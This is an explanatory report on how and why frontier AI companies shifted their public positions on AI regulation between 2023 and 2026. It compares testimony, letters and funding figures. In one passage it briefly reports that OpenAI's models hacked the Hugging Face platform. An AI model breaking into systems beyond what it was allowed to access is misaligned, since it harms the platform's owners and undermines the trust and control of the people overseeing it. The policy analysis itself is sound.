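# Why frontier AI companies changed their positions on regulation after 2024: four explanations and the evidence for each

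## What the companies said about regulation, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, with its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI; and Elon Musk's xAI, which news reports now call SpaceXAI. In 2023 the heads of several of these companies told the US government it should regulate them. By the spring of 2025 most were asking for voluntary arrangements and a federal law that would override state laws. In 2026 OpenAI again asked for binding rules, and Anthropic, which had never moved as far away from supporting regulation, asked for stricter rules than before.

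There are therefore two opposite shifts to explain. In the 2024–25 loosening, most of the companies moved away from statutory rules, and in the 2026 tightening, at least one moved back. Both are changes in policy positions, meaning what a company publicly asks governments to do or not to do in testimony, submissions, letters on bills and essays. The term excludes a company's internal safety policy and its lobbyists' private requests.

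### The terms of the debate

Under licensing, a developer needs a government permit before it builds or releases a model above some threshold, and the government can revoke that permit. A transparency law is much lighter, requiring the developer to publish how it manages catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but no official decides whether the model is safe enough to release. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a transparency law, as are New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In a third-party audit, experts who work for neither the company nor the regulator do the checking.

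Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The power comes from the supremacy clause of the US Constitution. *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), an opinion piece for Bloomberg Government, explains that Congress has to legislate to use it. Congress can replace state rules with a federal standard, or it can forbid the states to act without setting a standard of its own. Much of the argument since 2025 depends on which of these a company means when it asks for "national" rules.

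The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is the federal body that comes up most often. It tests models under voluntary agreements with companies and cannot stop a release.

### The requests of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the fullest request for regulation on 16 May 2023, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing called "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus of New York University (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, 2023).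 He also proposed safety standards, including specific tests that a model would have to pass before deployment. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would then audit whether the model met the stated thresholds (for the tests and audits, see the partial transcript on Hygonews).

GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman asked for oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

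In the written version of his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, submitted that June, Altman (2023) said that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release, had hired outside experts to attack the model, and had let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, check whether GPT-4 could carry out certain autonomous actions. Compulsory tests and audits would therefore have required roughly what OpenAI was already doing. The licence would have been new, because an official could have refused to grant it.

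Other companies' positions varied more than the phrase "they asked to be regulated" suggests. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed a licensing agency the same month in the blueprint *Governing AI*. Google told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that it preferred existing regulators, advised by a central standards body, to a new department for AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for testing and auditing before the same Senate subcommittee in July. CTech's *AI giants reverse course, push Trump to roll back regulations* treats the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed that May as a request for regulation. This reads too much into the statement, because the signatories called the risk a global priority but proposed no rule.

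### What changed in Washington

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the federal government. This is probably the closest the United States has come to a binding federal rule for frontier developers, but a president could revoke it at any time.

Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025 (Associated Press, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation*, 2026). Within a week he signed his own order, which aimed to remove barriers to American leadership in AI and gave officials 180 days to produce a plan. In February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on the plan to be submitted by 15 March. The companies' submissions are the main evidence for what they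 wanted in early 2025.

Congress then tried to preempt state AI laws without setting federal rules to replace them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order, so the order used Justice Department lawsuits and conditions on federal money to put pressure on states.

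The White House shifted its position somewhat in 2026. By early June it had issued an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) welcomed that month as a step forward. In late September, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary, 308-word White House accord on "Super Intelligence", under which the laboratories are to follow safety protocols and monitor their own progress.

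The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also cited an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The new Congress sits from January 2027. By the end of November 2026, Congress had not enacted a statute on frontier safety, so every position on "federal rules" in the table below concerns rules that were not yet law.

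### The loosening: from SB 1047 to the letter to Newsom

The companies were already divided in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on the liability of large-model developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic cautiously supported the amended text and Musk said California should probably pass it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

By the March 2025 submissions, the companies' requests had changed considerably. OpenAI proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between government and industry, according to Just Security's comparison of the submissions. The Commerce Department would run it, perhaps through a remodelled AI Safety Institute, as a single "front door" to the federal government. Companies that voluntarily shared data would get relief from the 781 AI bills that OpenAI counted in state legislatures. OpenAI tied the request to competition with China.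 Google also asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models, and opposed mandatory disclosures that might expose trade secrets or model architecture. Meta wanted an executive order confirming that developers may lawfully train on publicly available data. CTech, citing The New York Times, lists Meta, Google and OpenAI among the companies that urged the administration to block state rules.

In its submission, Anthropic, by contrast, asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and give it statutory authority to test models for national security risks. Just Security does not list the company among the supporters of preemption.

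In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) described the testimony as "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance there.

On 12 August 2025, while the California legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) published a letter to Governor Newsom. It asked him to treat a developer as compliant with California's requirements if the developer had entered a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, or had signed a parallel framework such as the European Union's code of practice for AI. It also asked for small developers to be exempt from duplicative state rules. It did not ask him to give up state regulation altogether. OpenAI argued that about 1,000 state bills could create inconsistent duties, that start-ups often cannot absorb the cost of these duties as large firms can, and that Chinese companies would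 ignore American state laws and benefit from the burden on their rivals.

Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could have met a binding Californian duty either by signing the European code or by making a federal agreement with CAISI. Both steps are voluntary. The legal duties behind the code, in the EU's AI Act, are binding, but a CAISI agreement carries no penalty and would have been enough on its own. OpenAI noted in the same text that it had already committed itself to both, so it would have been in compliance from the first day, apparently without doing anything more.

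OpenAI added that it had "consistently argued" for federal guidelines. This is fair as to the level of government, since Altman had asked for a federal agency in 2023. But he had wanted that agency to issue licences, which are stricter than guidelines.

### The tightening, and the record in one table

OpenAI's requests had changed again by the summer of 2026. In its policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) endorsed the approach of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and asked Congress for a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's public support for SB 53 as news in August, a month after OpenAI's models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but the June endorsement came before the hack.

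In the same month Amodei wrote that transparency no longer sufficed and that frontier models, like aircraft, should have to go through technical testing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out the corresponding framework. The autumn statements went further. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked for mandatory national regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Amodei asked for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Altman and Musk responded favourably to the proposal. On 30 November Anthropic published Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*.

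| Date | Company | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Federal licensing agency, tests before deployment, independent audits | Fox News; Hygonews |
| May 2023 | Microsoft | New agency to license the most capable models | Smith's blueprint |
| June 2023 | Google | Existing regulators with a central adviser, no new AI department | Google's comment to the Commerce Department |
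| August 2024 | OpenAI | Against SB 1047 | Letter to the bill's sponsor |
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Guarded support for the amended SB 1047 | Letter to Newsom |
| Summer 2024 | Google, Meta | Against SB 1047 | Letters on the bill |
| August 2024 | xAI | Musk: California should probably pass SB 1047 | Musk's post on X |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Voluntary federal partnership, relief from state laws | Just Security |
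| March 2025 | Google | Preemption of state frontier laws, limits on mandatory disclosure | Just Security |
| March 2025 | Meta | Federal action against state rules, legal cover for training data | CTech |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Statutory authority for the AI Safety Institute to test models | Just Security |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | "Sensible regulation" that does not slow the companies down | Fortune |
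| August 2025 | OpenAI | A CAISI agreement or the EU code to count as compliance with state law | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Support for SB 53 | Amodei |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Support for state transparency laws, CAISI evaluations by law, then preemption | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Compulsory testing, preemption only by an equally strong federal law | Amodei; Anthropic |
| 9 September 2026 | OpenAI | Mandatory federal rules, support for four more California bills | Lehane |
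| September 2026 | xAI | Musk favourable to Amodei's call for a slower pace | Karpf |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Signature of the voluntary White House accord | Associated Press |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Five principles for binding legislation, including limits on pace | Amodei |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI | Shared standards that limit superintelligence relative to people | OpenAI |

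### What changed in substance

OpenAI changed its position on other aspects of regulation, but hardly on which companies the rules should bind. In 2023, Altman said they should apply to the few companies with the largest models. The letter to Newsom included a plea for small developers. In 2026, Lehane wanted duties for a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and none for start-ups.

OpenAI's preference for federal rules also stayed the same in all three periods, but it changed its advice on what states should do until Congress acted. In 2025 it wanted them to defer to voluntary federal agreements. In 2026 it wanted them to keep legislating, so that their laws would converge on a national baseline that Congress could later adopt. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called this approach "reverse federalism". Lehane acknowledged in September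 that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the California bills it now backed, and gave the recent jump in capabilities as the reason. OpenAI still asked for preemption, but as the last step, after a federal law.

OpenAI's clearest reversal is on whether regulation should be legally binding. Altman's licence would have been compulsory, the 2025 partnership was voluntary, and the regulation that Lehane asked for is mandatory. But OpenAI has not fully returned to Altman's position. Lehane's list for Congress includes testing and independent assessment, cybersecurity, incident reporting and measures of progress towards self-improving AI, but no licence that an official could revoke. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) observes that OpenAI's statement of 30 November left open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would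 play.

Of the companies, Anthropic now holds the position closest to the one Altman described in 2023. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that independent testing shows to be unsafe, according to the summary in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Altman's tests came before deployment, but Amodei would start earlier, with compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. He also proposes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to help build its successor.

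Anthropic's position also changed, but it did not reverse and then return, as OpenAI's did. Through 2025 Anthropic campaigned for transparency laws, which are much weaker than licensing, because, Amodei says, the risks had not yet clearly arrived. It did not join the requests for preemption in March 2025. By June 2026 both companies accepted preemption in principle but differed on its terms. Anthropic would accept it only if the federal law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and only for the safety functions that law covered. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported in 2026 that the two also disagreed over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, although Lehane's September statement includes support for independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation.

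There is little evidence that the other four companies tightened their positions. Google, Meta and xAI signed an accord that nobody can enforce. Musk approved of an essay, which is not the same as taking a position on legislation. When the Associated Press asked Google about safety in October 2026, the company pointed to a post in which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote about testing its models and working to establish norms. Much of the industry took part in the 2024–25 loosening, but the public record shows the 2026 tightening mainly at OpenAI and Anthropic.

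### Four explanations

There are four explanations for why the companies changed position, and more than one may be true of the same company. The updated-beliefs explanation is that they changed their minds about the risks, or about which rules would work or could pass. The commercial explanation is that their need for revenue, capital or an edge over rivals changed. The accommodation explanation is that they wanted to win favour from, or avoid punishment by, people who held or were about to hold power in Washington. The China-race explanation is that they concluded regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China.

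## The first explanation: they changed their minds about the risks and about what rules can do

The updated-beliefs explanation mostly takes the companies at their word. Policy positions depend on beliefs about the world, so an honest company should change its position when it learns something that undermines those beliefs. If what OpenAI learned between 2023 and 2025 weakened the case for licensing and favoured restraint in regulation, we can explain its change of position without assuming a hidden motive.

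This explanation involves two kinds of belief, which can change in opposite directions. Risk beliefs are about how dangerous AI systems are or soon will be. Feasibility beliefs are about whether a rule would reduce the danger without imposing too great a burden, and whether a legislature would pass it. A chief executive may think the danger has grown since 2023 and still ask for less regulation, because he now expects regulators to regulate badly.

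### Altman's testimony of May 2025

Altman made the feasibility case to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. His most widely quoted answer was about government approval of models before release. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted it with his endorsement of licensing in the Senate two years earlier. Altman did call prior approval "disastrous", but he was responding to a description of the policy by the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz. According to Lima-Strong's transcript, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (2025), Cruz asked how harmful it would be to winning the AI race if America copied the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Few witnesses would have defended a process described in those terms. Lima-Strong's summary is less precise than the exchange, since it describes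 Altman as rejecting any requirement that developers vet their systems before release. Altman told another senator that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process, although the question was about voluntary testing.

Even with that allowance, he did reverse his position. The licence he proposed in 2023 was a form of prior approval, and he didn't tell Cruz that a lighter version would be acceptable, though he could have.

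Altman argued that AI needs computing power, algorithms and data, and that if rules restrict American companies on any of these, people will use a better product made elsewhere. He was nervous about "standards being set too early" and wanted the industry to work them out before a government body adopted them. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman said he didn't think the industry needed it, though it could help. He also said OpenAI's staff have a running joke about new features that are "not available in the EU", because a long process there delays models, and he thought a delay of some months was painful for users.

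Senator Brian Schatz then asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not and that some policy was good, but "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid that it could go too far. This is direct evidence that he changed his mind about what rules can do, but it is very limited because he did not say what he had learned.

Microsoft's Brad Smith, who had also supported licensing in 2023, shifted in a similar way at the same hearing. He agreed with Altman and warned that pre-approval requirements, "including at state levels", would slow innovation. Yet near the end he said that letting the federal government lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews" would help the industry grow. He may have objected more to fifty state governments conducting reviews than to pre-release review itself.

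### Fifty sets of rules

The argument about differing state laws is probably the easiest of the feasibility arguments to accept. A developer usually offers the same model throughout the country, so the model has to meet every state's requirements. Altman told Senator Cynthia Lummis that it was very difficult to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", and that some states had dozens of bills pending. Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, added that a company might invest heavily in a data centre and then find that local rules stopped it from fully using the site. The argument applies whether or not AI is dangerous, since two states' testing rules can be equally sensible but incompatible.

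But the argument about state bills concerns which government should regulate, and the licence proposed in 2023 was already federal. Someone who feared fifty state regimes and still believed in licensing would have had another reason to want that licence, and to want it sooner. Altman instead asked for a single federal framework that was "light touch". The number of state bills can explain why he wanted a single framework but not why he wanted a light one, which required the separate claim that strict rules do harm even when there is only one set of them.

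### Too little evidence to write precise rules

Amodei has made a more developed case that early rules would have missed their target. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Anthropic released in June 2026, starts from two general problems. Regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, a point he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. And people often cannot foresee what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

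Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help produce biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form the risks would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. A statute written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real sources of danger. His evidence is Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety rules. He says that when a company commits to a fixed list of requirements for future models, those that matter little may well take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. (The figure looks like an illustration, not a measurement.) A company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a statute. Amodei says these doubts were behind the mixed feelings about SB 1047 that he set out in two public letters in 2024.

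Transparency laws follow fairly naturally from this, because disclosures and incident reports give lawmakers evidence they can later use to aim stricter rules at the risks that prove real.

Amodei also gives a political reason. He says most policymakers and companies would not consider anything beyond a laissez-faire approach, so safety advocates, including Anthropic, pushed for transparency, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs. "These are not enough," he writes, "but they have felt like all that was possible." By his own account, Anthropic asked for less in this period than it thought the danger called for, so any company's submission may not fully reflect what the company believed.

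### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

On risk, Amodei dates the change to the months before June 2026. He singles out Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says showed that frontier models are a real danger to cybersecurity, and through it to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. He thinks biological risks may follow soon, and serious risks from autonomous AI not long after.

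His proposed rules follow the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or reverse a release only for risks in those four areas, with safeguards against political favouritism. The evaluator could be a federal agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

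The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's accompanying framework. The framework would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them within six months. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one.

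This is the best case for the updated-beliefs explanation because Amodei applies one principle throughout, that the strictness of the rules should follow the evidence of danger. By this principle, weak evidence in 2024 justified disclosure, and stronger evidence in 2026 justifies compulsory tests. He says harsher measures may be necessary if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, but he does not want to ask for them yet. The principle predates the essay. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of publishing a "regulatory ladder" of policies that become stricter as the risk increases.

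However, this argument has a gap. Mythos Preview provided evidence about cybersecurity, but the proposed power to block also covers three other areas where Amodei says serious danger "may" be coming. Either he now requires less evidence than he did in 2024, or he thinks a clear case in one area makes the forecasts in the others more believable. The second view is reasonable, but it is an inference from the cybersecurity evidence.

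Anthropic seems to have asked for more than had become politically feasible. Amodei writes that policymakers have become unusually open to action, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Axios also expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

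### One document, several motives: the Responsible Scaling Policy

Four months before the essay, Anthropic had loosened a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks first published in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old version set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed Anthropic to pausing if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

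This is a company policy, not a request to government. It is relevant because Anthropic and its staff explained the change at unusual length, and their reasons fit more than one of the four explanations.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, Anthropic cited an "anti-regulatory political climate", in which federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, it doubted that any company could put the highest safeguards in place alone. It quoted a report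 by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME a blunter reason, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*).

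Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, however, attributed it mainly to design flaws in the policy. Writing for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he said that staff had little idea how to prepare for the policy's highest levels, and that the prospect of a forced pause put pressure on their risk assessments. He said the change was not prompted by high risk from current systems or by a new realisation that regulation was unlikely, which he thought had been clear for some time.

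| Reason for dropping the pledge | Given by | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold | Anthropic | Updated beliefs, about risk |
| Washington now puts competitiveness and growth first | Anthropic | Updated beliefs, about what can pass |
| No company can build the highest safeguards alone | Anthropic | Updated beliefs, about what works |
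| Fixed thresholds distorted planning and risk assessment | Karnofsky | Updated beliefs, about what works |
| Rivals would not stop | Kaplan, in Slashdot | Commercial |
| A pause could do the company extreme damage | Karnofsky | Commercial |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The political climate would count as accommodation only if Anthropic had dropped the pledge to please the administration, and a company seeking favour would probably not describe the administration's outlook as an obstacle. Kaplan's remark about rivals can be a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because if the most careful developer pauses, a less careful one may take the lead. The announcement does not mention China.

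Whatever the motive, the argument about rivals is an argument for regulation. If one company would lose too much by stopping while the others continue, only a rule that binds all of them can make any of them stop. Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested this. Karnofsky accepted that companies could not keep the risks low without regulation, and wrote, "We can't leave this up to the companies". So Anthropic could relax its promise in February and ask for compulsory rules in June without contradicting itself.

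### Does the explanation fit the record?

Changed beliefs about risk are a poor explanation for why companies loosened their positions in 2024–25. Language models were essentially chat interfaces when Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023. By its account, they had since gained the ability to browse the web, run code, operate computers and carry out long tasks on their own, and each new ability had brought new risks. If companies had been responding only to the danger, they should have asked for more regulation in 2025 than in 2023, but most asked for less.

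Experience with improving models does not seem to have made the executives less afraid. Altman told the Senate he was proud of OpenAI's safety record and that the public generally found its models safe, but at the same hearing he described systems "capable of things that we can't quite wrap our heads around" and urged humility and some caution. Anthropic was becoming more pessimistic about the risks. It switched on stricter safeguards the same month because, as Karnofsky recalls, it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping to produce weapons was low.

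The better reply is that the companies' beliefs about which rules were feasible changed separately from their beliefs about the risks, and changed more. This is coherent, and part of it is easy to believe. State bills had multiplied, Biden's executive order was gone, and strict federal rules clearly had little chance in 2025. But someone who thinks a good rule cannot pass will ordinarily still call it good, or ask for a weaker one as a first step. Altman said prior approval would do harm. This reply explains that only if he changed his mind about whether such rules work, and there is little public evidence of that beyond his own word. He mentioned delays in Europe without naming a product or giving a precise figure. OpenAI had no experience of an American licence, because nobody had ever introduced one.

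Anthropic's change of mind is much better documented. It ran a rule-based system on itself for more than two years, published a report on its safeguards in May 2025, and can say which parts of the system worked. For example, its restrictions on chemical and biological misuse led it to build better filters, while its highest thresholds produced confusion. Much of this is still the company's own testimony, but it is detailed, some of it is unflattering, and the letters on SB 1047 show that Amodei had doubts about premature rules at the time. However, Anthropic's requests to government changed least, which weakens the updated-beliefs explanation. There is no comparable evidence of changed beliefs for OpenAI, Google and Meta, which moved furthest or were already opposed to strict rules.

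This explanation fits the 2026 tightening much better. In February Anthropic called the evidence of risk ambiguous. Mythos Preview then provided a vivid example of the risk, and in June Anthropic asked for binding rules. OpenAI similarly said that a jump in capabilities made it reconsider. Greater concern about risk would at least explain the direction of these changes, though a company with some other reason to want regulation in 2026 could have cited the same events.

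### Sincere beliefs that incentives produce

So far the question has been whether the executives believed what they said. They may have believed all of it and still have been influenced by money or politics through motivated reasoning, the tendency to weigh evidence so that it supports the conclusion one wants to reach. A person who reasons this way isn't lying. They accept welcome arguments quickly, demand far more proof of unwelcome ones, and believe they have judged the evidence fairly.

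Karnofsky describes the conditions for this bias from inside Anthropic. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down on its own. That could have severely damaged the company, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls, but he can hardly be certain, because the same bias would affect his judgment of them.

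Karnofsky's remedy was to let staff report high risk without triggering a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the candour but objected that Anthropic would now release models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. Both have a point, because replacing a fixed threshold with a flexible policy moves the pressure from measuring the risk to deciding how to respond to it. Karnofsky grants that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning.

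Altman's testimony raises the same difficulty. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a changed mood, which combines the commercial and accommodation explanations. Altman came close to conceding the commercial part when, while arguing that American companies had to win on products, he told the senators, "obviously I'm talking my book a little bit, but I really do believe it". To talk one's book is to argue for what benefits one's own investments. Altman saw no conflict between self-interest and sincerity, and a person can have both.

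The updated-beliefs explanation therefore competes with the other three only if it means that new evidence changed the executives' minds and would have done so even if their companies had stood to lose by it. Their sincerity doesn't establish that. Altman's fear of overregulation in 2025 does not meet this standard, because it suited a company that needed to raise capital and release products quickly. Amodei's call for a government power to block models does somewhat better, since the power would apply to Anthropic's own releases, but it would also bind Anthropic's largest competitors.

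## The second explanation: money and competition

A rule costs a company less when its competitors have to obey it too. Much of the commercial explanation follows from this and from how much money frontier developers now have at stake.

This explanation can hold even if everyone involved was honest and cared about safety. A developer that has promised large payments for computing power loses more for every month a regulator holds up a product. Investors who expect such delays will pay less for the company's shares. And if rivals are only months behind, a company that is delayed when they are not may lose customers permanently.

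Anthropic's accounts give some idea of what a delay could cost. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, including $11.6 billion in the second quarter, about $7 billion more than in the first. If new models produced all of that growth, a three-month wait for approval would have postponed about $7 billion of sales. This estimate is generous, because older models would have kept selling and demand was growing anyway. But Anthropic also spent about $1.5 billion a month on computing over those six months, and The New Republic reports that it cannot cancel most of its computing contracts.

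To use invented percentages, if investors see a 10 per cent chance of a rule that would reduce a company's value by a tenth, they should pay 1 per cent less for the company. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is $15 billion. It is unclear whether investors do this. In Semafor's *Silicon Valley's go-to fixer on AI's unfixable problem* (2026), the interviewer Rohan Goswami summed up the political adviser Bradley Tusk's business by saying that venture capitalists and many chief executives had long mispriced regulatory risk because they didn't understand it.

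Competition affects which rules a company will accept. A developer with a three-month lead loses it if a regulator delays that developer alone by three months, but keeps it if all its competitors are delayed too. Such a company would prefer no rule to a common rule, and a common rule to one that applied only to itself. It might still ask for the common rule if it expected an accident, a state law or its own safety policy to slow it down anyway. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus, as quoted by The New Republic, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

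### How much money is at stake

The most reliable figures for Anthropic come from that prospectus. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* described a draft of it. Amodei (2025) gave an earlier revenue figure in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Other figures are less reliable. Kahn (2026) repeated a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, and Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) repeated a valuation from the Financial Times. The value at listing comes from Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the company. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, and the figures for it below come from its funding announcements and Altman.

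Several entries are run rates, which scale revenue from a recent month or quarter up to a full year. For a company growing this fast, the run rate is much higher than revenue over the past twelve months.

| Date | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI: valuation of $157 billion | Company announcement |
| March 2025 | OpenAI: valuation of $300 billion | Company announcement |
| October 2025 | Anthropic: run rate of $7 billion, up from $1 billion nine months earlier | Company statement, Amodei |
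| November 2025 | OpenAI: run rate above $20 billion expected by year's end; computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years | Altman, on X |
| December 2025 | Anthropic: valuation of $300 billion in a funding round still under way | Financial Times, in Semafor |
| All of 2025 | Anthropic: revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, operating loss of more than $8 billion | Draft prospectus, in Reuters |
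| May 2026 | Anthropic: valuation of $965 billion | Funding round, in Kahn |
| August 2026 | Anthropic: run rate of $65 billion | Unnamed sources, in Kahn |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: valuation of about $1.5 trillion at listing | Hot Air |

Reports differ on how much Anthropic has committed to spend on computing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* lists contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX that add up to as much as $390 billion. The New Republic, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives $475 billion over the next decade, Reuters gives $518 billion, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives roughly $800 billion. These totals may cover different contracts or periods. Even the lowest is about 85 times Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but only six times the run rate reported for August 2026.

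Anthropic's leaders could probably ignore annoyed investors for some time, but not the computing contracts, which only continued growth or new capital can pay for. Reuters found that the company's seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single share, and Mowshowitz calculates that it still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised.

OpenAI depended more visibly on its investors in 2025. It began as a non-profit in 2015, and in 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investment but capped the returns, at 100 times the original stake for the first investors. When OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion in March 2025, the main backer, the Japanese group SoftBank, disclosed that the sum could fall to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, turning the subsidiary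 into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The company now has ordinary shares with no cap on returns, but the non-profit, rather than the shareholders, still appoints its board.

Under the commercial explanation, the restructuring gave OpenAI a concrete motive in 2025. With the cap on returns gone, investors could gain without limit from the company's growth, and SoftBank's condition set a deadline for restructuring during the months when OpenAI was asking Washington for voluntary rules. The restructuring can't explain why Google and Meta made similar requests in March 2025, because they can pay for AI out of their advertising profits. Their motive would have to be the cost of the rules themselves or competition with their rivals.

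### Avoiding delay and reassuring buyers

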